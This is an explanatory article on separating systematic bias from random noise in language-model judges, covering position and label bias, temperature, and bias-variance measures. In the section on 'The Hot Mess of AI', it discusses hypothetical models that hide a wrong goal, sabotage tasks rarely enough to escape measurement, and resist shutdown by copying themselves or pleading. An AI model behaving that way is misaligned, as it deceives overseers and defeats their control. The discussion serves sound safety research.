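# Telling systematic bias from random inconsistency in the judgments of language models

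## What bias and noise mean in a model's answers

Researchers now use language models to make judgments, such as which of two essays reads better, whether a solution is right, or how strongly to agree with a statement. If a researcher asks for the same judgment a hundred times, the answers seldom split evenly. The imbalance may come from systematic bias, a departure from some standard that keeps its direction when the researcher repeats the question and when they change it in ways that should not matter. It may also come from random inconsistency, in which case another hundred answers could lean the other way. A single tally cannot separate the two. They need different remedies because collecting more answers averages out random inconsistency but does not reduce systematic bias.

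The problem matters in practice because models increasingly grade other models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential paper on the practice, presented low cost at scale as an advantage and documented the first known biases. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how these "judges", first used to score finished texts, are now also used to give feedback during training and to label data. A judge's unnoticed bias can therefore be passed on to models trained with its feedback or labels.

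### How a model arrives at an answer

A probe is a question that a researcher puts to a model in order to measure a judgment, preference or belief. The model builds its reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows, and a standard formula turns the scores into token probabilities. A token i with score z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

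where T is the temperature, a setting that users can often choose. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

If a probe allows only the answers A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.70 at a temperature of 1, a hundred draws will produce about 70 A's. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. At a temperature of 2 it falls to 0.60, and as the temperature approaches zero the model answers A practically every time. A remains more likely than B at all of these settings, but the size of the gap changes, so a figure like "70%" means little without the temperature. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each step involves its own random draws, so the final share of A's combines the results of many different reasoning paths.

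The answer distribution is how often a model gives each answer over many trials. Any imbalance in it is called a lean while its cause is still unknown.

### Four routes to 70 out of 100

Suppose a researcher shows a model two texts, always with text A first, and asks which is better. This is a forced choice, so the model may not call it a tie. The model chooses A in 70 of 100 trials.

Perhaps the model prefers what A says. If that preference departs from the standard the researcher has in mind, it is a content bias.

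Format bias is a systematic preference for a position, label or response format, regardless of what the option says. For example, a model may choose whichever text comes first, even when the texts are swapped. *PerSo* (2026), a study of how models judge persuasion, presented pairs of persuaders in random order, so the share of first-slot choices measured position bias directly. Twelve of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

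The wording of a question can also bias a model's answers. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of asking "Which item would you select first?" instead of asking which item the model prefers. The word "first" might favour items that come earlier in the alphabet. More often, the paper found no obvious reason why one phrasing strengthened a particular bias and another weakened it, so these effects are hard to predict by reading the prompt.

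The remaining explanation is chance. A model with no preference behaves like a fair coin, which gives 50 heads in 100 tosses on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Seventy heads is four standard deviations above that average, and a fair coin gives 70 or more about once in 25,000 runs of 100 tosses. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for 70 out of 100 if the trials are independent. It is a good explanation when there are few trials, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses 17% of the time. It can also be a good explanation when there are many trials but they aren't independent. If a researcher asks ten questions ten times each, and the model answers each question the same way every time, the 100 answers carry about as much information as ten coin tosses.

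In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per task, and calculated that an answer needed at least 33 of the 50 votes for its lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the answer in the first slot won the majority in 21 of the 29 tasks. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only 2.4% of the time. With GPT-4.1-mini, the first slot won 17 tasks, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 46% of the time. Both judges leaned towards the first slot, but only GPT-4o-mini's lean was clearly greater than chance would explain. When Yagubyan reworded the request without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested.

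### Splitting the error in two

The standard model of measurement treats every answer as a sum:

observed answer = reference point + bias + noise

Researchers measure bias and noise as departures from a reference answer or distribution of answers. Bias is the part of the departure that stays the same from one answer to the next. Noise is the part that varies with no stable direction, so it averages zero in the long run. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman describes bias as the average of the errors and noise as their variability. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference with teams at a shooting arcade. One team's shots all land in the same area away from the bull's-eye, so an onlooker could predict where the next one will land, whereas noise gives no basis for such a prediction.

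To measure the total, statisticians square each error and take the average. If b is the bias and e the noise in one answer, the squared error is (b + e)², which expands to b² + 2be + e². Over many answers the middle term disappears, because e averages zero and b does not change. What remains is

mean squared error = bias² + variance

where the variance is the average of e², the square of the spread.

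Suppose two models each report a probability many times, and the reference point is 0.50. The steady model's answers average 0.62 with a spread of 0.05, while the scattered model's average 0.51 with a spread of 0.12.

| | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | After averaging nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 0.0144 | 0.0025 | 0.0169 | 0.0147 |
| Scattered model | 0.0001 | 0.0144 | 0.0145 | 0.0017 |

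The two models have similar total error, but the scattered model's error is mostly variance and the steady model's is mostly bias. Averaging nine independent answers divides the variance by nine and leaves the bias unchanged. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the same pattern in a reasoning model. Here, averaging removes 88% of the scattered model's error but only 13% of the steady model's.

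*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to models that grade their own solutions, where each answer is either right or wrong. If p is the probability that the model scores a wrong solution at least as high as a right one, the expected error is p = p² + p(1 − p), where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. For p = 0.1 the terms are 0.01 and 0.09, and for p = 0.9 they are 0.81 and 0.09. The variance is the same, although the first model ranks the pair correctly 90% of the time and the second only 10%. When the researchers spent more computation on repeated scoring, variance generally fell, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Past that point, the extra scoring mostly made the models more consistent about pairs they ranked wrongly. By extrapolating the trend, the researchers estimated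 that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error.

Adding different judges reduces bias only to the extent that their biases differ. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that twelve judges whose individual biases correlate at 0.9 reduce those biases about as much as 1.1 independent judges would, while their noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. Judging the panel only by the stability of its average would therefore greatly overstate its accuracy.

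### Choosing the reference point

These calculations all need a reference point because bias, as Hägele and colleagues write, is "only defined relative to a target". Studies of language models use three kinds of target.

The plainest standard for measuring bias is a correct answer. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote short answers to science questions along with ten-point checklists, and so knew which points each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5, as judge, gave credit for 10.4% of the absent points and denied it for 0.1% of the present ones. Because the errors were almost all in the same direction, they show a bias towards leniency, which added about half a point per answer.

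Many probes have no correct answer, but researchers can still test a model's judgments for symmetry. A model comparing two texts should choose the same one when their order is swapped, and checking this doesn't require deciding which text is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applied this test to 1,120 pairs of answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed it on 25.3% of the pairs, Qwen-3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. The test can reveal a dependence on position, but not a bad preference that the model applies equally in both orders.

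The third kind is a human population. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) subtracted average human ratings from model ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. On informativeness, Claude's ratings averaged 0.101 points below the human ratings, and GPT-4o's averaged 0.461 points above them. On helpfulness, every model judge averaged about 0.4 points above the human raters. These figures depend on the quality of the human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues point to vague instructions and shifting definitions in two decades of human evaluation, and doubt that agreement with human raters shows much until someone has checked the quality of their ratings.

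Changing the reference point can create or remove a bias even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model puts the probability of agreeing with some statement at 0.62, and 62% of a surveyed population agrees. The model has no bias relative to that population, but it has a bias of 0.12 relative to an even split. *Bouba Beats Kiki* uses "bias" in the purely statistical sense of a tendency to favour one class of outputs, which doesn't imply a mistake in reasoning.

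### Contradiction without randomness

Bias can make a model's answers inconsistent, just as noise can. For example, a model that always picks the first option chooses X when shown texts X and Y in that order, and Y when the order is reversed. It contradicts itself on every pair, but anyone who knows the rule can predict each contradiction.

Randomising the order of the texts is good practice for other reasons, but it can completely hide a model's habit of choosing by position. Each text comes first in about half the trials, so a model that always picks the first text will choose each one about half the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes that a model choosing only by position scores 0.5 in any comparison. Across 27 runs in which models chose between human and machine-written texts, it found that the proportion of trials in which the model chose the first text ranged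 from 0.109 to 0.923. This proportion was not always stable for the same model and comparison. In two runs of one comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text in 11% of trials in one run and 49% in the other.

Counting a judge's contradictions is therefore not enough to separate bias from noise. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders under forced choice. The share of pairs in which a judge picked the same slot both times, and so reversed its verdict, ran from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that tossed a fair coin would also pick the same slot twice in about half of all pairs, so 53% could come from a strong slot habit, near-random answers or a mixture of the two. Checking which slot the judge picked in the reversed pairs helps to tell these apart, because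 random picks would split about evenly between the slots, while a slot habit would favor one.

### Reliability and validity

Two older terms from the testing of people cover much of the same ground. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If the true quality of a set of essays has a variance of 4 and a judge adds noise with a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. If the same judge grades a more uniform set, with a true variance of 1, reliability drops to 0.50 even though the judge's noise is the same. In a simulation, Zhu held a judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only the spread of the answers it graded, and a common reliability coefficient went from 0.01 to 0.68. Reliability therefore depends on both the judge and the material, so comparing two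 judges by figures from different sets can be badly misleading.

Validity is the degree to which scores measure what they are supposed to measure. A judge that graded essays by length alone would rank them in the same order every time, so it would be highly reliable, but its scores would not be a valid measure of quality. Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

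Most checks on model judges test whether verdicts change when they should stay the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, object that a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass every such check. They also made small edits to scientific claims that should change the verdict, because they altered how far each claim overreached its evidence. Seven judges, compared at similar levels of steadiness, kept their verdict through 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered, so a test for noise would have passed them.

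*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) explains two more terms that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein apply to human judges. Occasion noise comes from passing conditions such as fatigue, and pattern noise comes from a judge's own way of treating particular cases. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) applies both terms to language models. Arbuzov instead counts a quirk that recurs in every judgment as bias, and uses "noise" only for what changes from one judgment to the next.

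### Three tests for a lean

To find out which process causes a lean, a researcher can change one thing and see what happens to the 70. Repeating means sending exactly the same prompt again. The variation among those answers is sampling noise, the only kind that repeating reveals. Reordering and rewording are perturbations, changes to a prompt that should not change the right answer. Reordering swaps the two texts, and rewording asks the same thing in other words.

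A model's reaction to one wording looks like a bias when the same prompt is repeated, because it recurs every time. Across many equivalent wordings, such reactions point in different directions. The differences between the average answers to each wording make up the wording variance, a form of noise that Zhu warns no number of repeats of one prompt can measure. Rewording can also fail to reveal a habit of choosing the first slot, which can look like a preference for text A when text A is always listed first.

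The table gives the result to expect from each process acting alone, starting from 70 choices of text A in the first slot.

| Process behind the 70 | Repeat (whole prompt fixed) | Reorder (texts and wording fixed) | Reword (texts and order fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for what text A says | Text A stays near 70 | Text A stays near 70, now from the second slot | Text A stays near 70 |
| Habit of choosing the first slot | First slot stays near 70 | First slot stays near 70, so text A drops to about 30 | First slot stays near 70 |
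| Reaction to this one wording | Lean stays near 70 | Lean stays with the text or with the slot, whichever the wording favours | Lean shrinks, vanishes or reverses |
| Chance | Falls back towards 50 | Falls back towards 50 | Falls back towards 50 |

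## Repeating the same question

Repeating the same prompt can show that a model's preference for one answer is not due to chance. But the content, order and wording stay the same in every trial, so any of them could be causing the preference. Repetition also gives no information about whether the preferred answer is better.

### How many repeats are enough

A share measured over a limited number of trials comes out a little differently each time. The standard error gives the typical gap between the measured share and the true one:

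standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a share p measured over n independent trials is √(p(1 − p) / n). For 70 out of 100, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 0.046. Two standard errors either way gives a range of 0.61 to 0.79, and ranges built like this contain the true share about 95% of the time. For 7 out of 10, the standard error is 0.145, and the range of 0.41 to 0.99 includes an even split.

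The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many. Telling a 51 to 49 lean from an even split takes about 10,000 trials.

The formula fails when all the answers agree, because it then gives a standard error of zero, even after only three trials. A model that gives some other answer 10% of the time will still give 30 identical answers in a row about 4% of the time. Thirty matching answers therefore rule out frequent but not occasional disagreement.

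### Three ways to average 3

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its answers. Dividing by its largest possible value puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalized entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i / log k

where p_i is the share of answer i and k is the number of answers allowed. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it gives all of them equally often. A 90 to 10 split has a normalized entropy of 0.47, but a 70 to 30 split has 0.88, which looks close to random even though a fair coin would hardly ever produce it in 100 tosses. Entropy is therefore a poor way to detect a moderate lean. It is more useful for describing answers with several options, such as ratings.

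Suppose a model rates the same statement 100 times on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings average 3.

| Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundred 3s | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Twenty of each rating | 3 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Fifty 1s and fifty 5s | 3 | 2 | 0.43 |

The standard deviation is largest for the split between 1 and 5, while entropy is largest for the even spread. The two measures differ because entropy ignores the distance between ratings, so fifty 1s and fifty 2s would also have an entropy score of 0.43.

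If a model answers 3 all hundred times, that suggests a settled, middling judgment, but the model might instead have a habit of choosing the midpoint whatever the statement, which would be a format bias. To check, a researcher can ask it to rate statements that clearly deserve a 1 or a 5.

The even spread may mean that the model has no judgment and is guessing. A model that reasons before it answers could also produce this spread by reaching a firm but different conclusion in each trial. The ratings would look the same either way, so the researcher would have to read the reasoning to tell which happened.

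When repeated ratings split between 1 and 5, the model is often switching between two interpretations of the question. For example, it may rate a drug's safety sometimes at the normal dose and sometimes at an overdose. It may also interpret the question the same way each time but reach opposite judgments. In both cases, the ratings average to 3, which the model never gave as an answer.

### Why temperature 0 does not solve the problem

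Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to remove sampling noise. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.51 and answer B 0.49 at a temperature of 1, the formula in the previous section puts the probability of A at 0.60 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.98 at 0.01. At 0 the model answers A every time, as would a model that started at 99 to 1. Measured against an even split, the bias grows from 0.01 to 0.50, although only the temperature has changed.

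One way around this is to read the token probabilities directly, where the interface provides them. They would show the 51 to 49 lean in a single call. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, lists this as an option. Another is to run the model several times at its default temperature and report the mean, mode, median and standard deviation. Token probabilities are less informative when a model reasons before answering, because the reasoning may have already determined the answer, and a different line of reasoning might have led to the opposite one.

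Even at temperature 0, a model's answers are not perfectly repeatable. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests a server is handling together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across several kinds of chip and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. When a model is almost evenly split between answers A and B, their probabilities fall in that middle range, so a small shift could change the result of 100 repeats from all A to all B. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, explains that reasoning models are especially vulnerable because an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

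Commercial interfaces give researchers even less control. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI does not let users set GPT-5's temperature. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of finding personal details in medical notes, reports the same restriction for Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon's cloud service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a temperature of 0, but its false alarm count on the same ten notes still ranged from 310 to 329 over five runs.

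The same prompt can also produce different answer distributions at different times, because a provider may change the model, its hidden instructions or the hardware. The two GPT-3.5 runs described earlier, which chose the first text 11% and 49% of the time, took place on the same day. A hundred repeats sent within a minute show only how the service behaved during that minute. Researchers can guard against such changes by spreading trials over several days and alternating between the prompts they want to compare.

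### Fifty votes on each pair

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, described earlier, two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, set the temperature to 1 and allowed ties. The flip rate, the share of trials whose verdict differed from the most common one, averaged 13.6% across the two judges.

Flip rates varied widely around that average. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten. But each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning task where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict, a tie, received only 44% of the votes.

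Two trials of the same question disagree more often than the flip rate suggests, because either one can depart from the model's usual verdict. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, they disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

The trials were not identical, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers. Some of the flips may therefore come from position rather than sampling noise. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50% when votes are counted by the text chosen rather than by its position. The paper also uses the letter A both for the answer shown first and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from the effect of authorship. Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini's apparent preference for the first answer could partly be a preference for answers from its own model family.

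At temperature 0, with ten trials per question, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and the way servers group requests, but the changing order could also have contributed.

To find out how many trials a stable verdict needs, Yagubyan repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 50 trials and compared each sample's majority verdict with the full result. A single trial matched the full result 86.6% of the time. Three trials matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 trials on average. On questions with flip rates below 10%, three trials were enough to reach 95%. On the other questions, 15 trials reached only 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%.

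If a judge picks one answer 90% of the time, the majority of 11 votes will almost always be for that answer. If it picks the answer 60% of the time, the majority will favor it about 75% of the time, and at 51% the figure is only 53%. Raising that figure to 95% for a judge with a 51 to 49 lean would take nearly 7,000 votes, so a researcher might reasonably report that the judge has no useful preference.

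Yagubyan also asked the judges to score each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The average scores of the paired answers differed by 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, while repeated scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.60. So in many of the comparisons, the judges had to choose between answers that their own scores barely distinguished.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited a task in which models infer the structure of prompts. It found that the evaluation's conclusions could change depending only on which set of repeated answers the researchers had drawn.

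### When every vote agrees and the verdict is wrong

Yagubyan used the judge's own majority verdict over 50 trials as the standard. A judge with a strong bias would match that standard on the first try, so a stable verdict is no evidence that the verdict is right. Adding other judges helps only if they don't share the bias.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to estimate how far to trust a panel's verdict on a single item without knowing the correct answer. They used panels of five to 17 models on five benchmarks, where the majority was wrong on between 19% and 37% of items. Their risk score combines three warning signs:

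- U, how close the panel's pooled probability is to an even split
- C, how uncertain the individual judges are and how badly their confidence fits a prediction made from the other judges
- S, how much the probabilities move when the researchers swap the answers or change the grading instructions

The researchers convert each sign into a percentile, so 0.84 means that an item looks at least as risky as 84% of a reference set. They then calculate

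risk = 1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3)

For one item that the panel got wrong, the percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75. None was extreme, and together they give a risk of 0.79.

On average across the benchmarks, the score ranked a wrong verdict as riskier than a right one 70% of the time. The best simpler measure, the entropy of the panel's average probability, did so 67% of the time. If a researcher accepted only the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk, 14.7% of them would be wrong, compared with 17.4% using entropy. These gains are modest, and the estimates are less certain on the two smallest benchmarks, which had 83 and 40 test items.

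When at least 80% of the judges agreed on an item, entropy gave little information, but the new score still separated right from wrong verdicts better than the alternatives on all five benchmarks. In one case, every judge chose the same answer and the reference label was the other answer. An exceptionally high S revealed the error. Repeating the original prompt could not have revealed it, because S depends on changing the prompt.

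### The Hot Mess of AI

*The Hot Mess of AI* uses repeated sampling to study whether advanced AI systems, if they fail, will consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended or fail in a different way each time. Hägele and colleagues treat consistent failure as bias and inconsistent failure as variance, and measure how much of a model's error each accounts for.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge questions), SWE-bench (real software problems to fix), and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On the safety questions, all 30 trials used the same prompt. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three answers with each, so the measured variance includes some effect of changing the examples as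 well as sampling noise.

For multiple-choice questions, the main analysis replaces squared error with a measure based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This describes how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p:

KL(p, q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when the two are identical. In each trial the model gives every option a probability, and these form the set f. The researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities over all trials and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1, which gives the typical answer, f̄. If y is the correct answer, with a probability of 1 on the right option, then

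bias² = KL(y, f̄)

variance = average of KL(f̄, f)

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

For a set of questions, the measure is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. Suppose two models each answer a two-option question twice.

| | Probability on the right answer, two trials | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering model | 0.9, then 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0.42 |
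| Steady model | 0.3, then 0.3 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |

Their total errors are equal, but the steady model makes the same mistake each time. The wavering model is almost as inconsistent as possible, yet more than half of its error counts as bias, because its typical answer is an even split and the right answer is not. Thirty samples were enough for stable averages over a whole benchmark, but not necessarily for a single question.

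The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. This held across the models and tasks when the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the rise. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in both halves. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and it lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

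The results on model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

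The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, and the comparison of model sizes added Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The work dates from the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, including the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned above. It is unclear whether the pattern holds for them.

### Do varying errors rule out a consistent wrong goal?

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that their paper defined "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense but drew conclusions that depend on the everyday meaning. RobertM also thought the abstract selectively emphasized results in which larger models were more incoherent. In Gemma 3, for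 example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

Members of the research team replied in the comments on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*. They agreed that the term had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They also accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and revised their blog post. They conceded less about the findings. One member argued that two of the three main settings showed error-incoherence rising with measures of intelligence, although one of these was a survey in which people ranked AI systems, animals, humans and organisations by their impressions.

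A more basic disagreement is about deception. RobertM wrote that the paper more or less assumes that a model won't hide a wrong goal, and told another commenter that such a model could look inconsistent but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. In reply to the post, the research team wrote that a deceptive model fits the framework well, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted and so would show up as bias.

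A hidden goal need not show up as bias. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages its task in 1% of trials and does it properly in the rest. Scoring each trial as a success or failure gives an average error of 0.01, a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0099, so error-incoherence is 99% even though every failure served the same goal. There is also a 74% chance that 30 samples would contain no sabotage. A wrong goal produces mostly bias only if the model acts on it in most trials.

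The result also depends on how finely researchers classify the outcomes. If a model answers a four-option question 30 times and picks each wrong option ten times, a third of its squared error across the four options is variance. If the researchers record only "right" or "wrong", none of the error is variance. Similarly, a model that consistently aims to avoid being shut down might vary its actions, copying itself in one trial, stalling in another and pleading in a third.

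None of this undermines the link between long reasoning and inconsistent errors, which the team calls its most robust finding. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what the link shows about models. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available options than a short one. If so, the pattern could come from the questions and would appear with any model that reasoned about them. Splitting the answers to each question at the median reasoning length does not rule this out, because the longer chains would still be able to justify more options.

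*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes three failures that can all add to the same variance. A model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values badly. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision, then offering the model a way to ask for more information, to see which failures disappear. It reports no results, but the proposal follows the same logic as reordering and rewording.

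## Changing the order and labels of the options

Swapping two texts and asking again can show whether a model prefers one of the texts or one of the positions. Many researchers make the swap but report only the average over both orders, which hides any preference for a position.

### Two orders, two numbers

Let a be the probability that the model picks text x when x comes first, and b the probability that it picks x when x comes second. Then

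content preference = (a + b) / 2

pull of the first slot = (a − b) / 2

The content preference is how often the model chooses x, as a share of all choices, when both orders occur equally often. A value of 0.5 means that the model prefers neither text. The pull is zero if order makes no difference and negative if the model favours the second slot. The two numbers contain the same information as a and b, because their sum is a and the content preference minus the pull is b.

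| Model | a | b | Content preference | Pull of the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the first slot | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leans towards both x and the first slot | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A researcher who always puts x first measures only a, the rate at which the model picks x when x comes first. This rate is 1 both for a model that always picks x and for a model that always picks the first slot. If the researcher uses both orders but reports only the average, a model that always picks the first slot gets 0.5, as does a model that picks at random with equal probability.

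The preference and the pull are both subject to sampling noise. With 50 trials in each order, the standard error of each for the model in the last row is ½√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 50), or 0.039. The pull of 0.30 is therefore clearly above zero, but the preference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.68.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) shows that averaging over both orders of the options can hide a model's bias towards one letter. The researchers gave nine models 18 moral and workplace dilemmas, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times and so chose each side 20 times. Its average was exactly 0.50, the same as for a model whose answers were evenly split in each order. The researchers therefore counted the dilemmas on which a model's majority letter was the same in both orders. There were 11 for Opus and 18 for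 DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

A model that answered by coin toss would also repeat its majority letter on some dilemmas. Two sets of 20 tosses both avoid a tie 68% of the time, and their majorities match in half of those cases, so the model would repeat its letter on about 34% of dilemmas, or six of 18. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on nine, which is too few to rule out chance.

### Why the mixed case gives 0.60 or 0.66

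Averaging 0.9 and 0.3 to get 0.60 assumes that a slot adds or removes a fixed number of percentage points. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the probability of an answer as proportional to the model's bias towards the answer's label and position, multiplied by the model's belief about the answer's content.

With two options, the bias then multiplies the odds of x, which are the probability of picking x divided by the probability of not picking it. The odds are 9 when x comes first (0.9 / 0.1) and 0.43 when it comes second (0.3 / 0.7). If putting x first multiplies its odds by some factor and putting it second divides them by the same factor, the factor cancels when the two odds are multiplied. The product is 3.86, and its square root, 1.96, is the odds due to content alone, which correspond to a probability of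 1.96 / 2.96, or 0.66.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the same calculation is an average of log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85. Their average is 0.67, which converts back to a probability of 0.66. The plain average is lower because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The slot can raise x by only 24 points, from 0.66 to 0.90, but an equal push in the other direction lowers it by 36 points, to 0.30.

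A third mechanism would also produce 0.9 and 0.3: the model takes the first slot regardless of the texts in 60% of trials and chooses x in 75% of the others. Two orders alone are not enough to identify the mechanism, so the size of the preference is uncertain. All three estimates still agree on its direction, because each exceeds 0.5 exactly when a + b exceeds 1.

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, which changes 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.99 and 0.16 and lowers the plain average to 0.57. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the first slot every time, so its choices no longer show its preference for x.

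### Separating position from label

In most prompts the option labelled A also comes first, so swapping the texts cannot distinguish a habit of answering A from a habit of choosing the first slot. Swapping the labels independently of the texts separates the two habits, but it requires four versions of each prompt. Suppose that, averaged over both texts, a model chooses the first slot 80% of the time when it is labelled A and 40% when it is labelled B. The usual layout would show only the 80%. If the two effects simply add, being first adds 10 percentage points to an option's rate (the average of 80 and 40, minus 50) and being labelled A adds 20 (half the difference).

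Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, ran this design on a 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked it which of two sets of items, such as countries, was closer to a reference set labelled A, and varied the order of the sets and of the labels B and C. GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time and B over C 74% of the time. In the most obvious layout, with the labels in alphabetical order and the question asking which set was closer, both biases favored the same answer, which GPT-4 gave 92% of the time. Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the label bias but strengthened the position bias, raising the first option's share from 54% to 73%.

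Whether the labels or the order of the options causes more bias depends on the model. Zheng and colleagues moved the right answers to multiple-choice questions between the labels A, B, C and D, and measured how much accuracy varied from label to label. For GPT-3.5 the standard deviation was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B could appear in any slot, but it fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its answer. They concluded that the letters were the main cause, although in some other models, such as Llama-30B, much of the bias remained without them.

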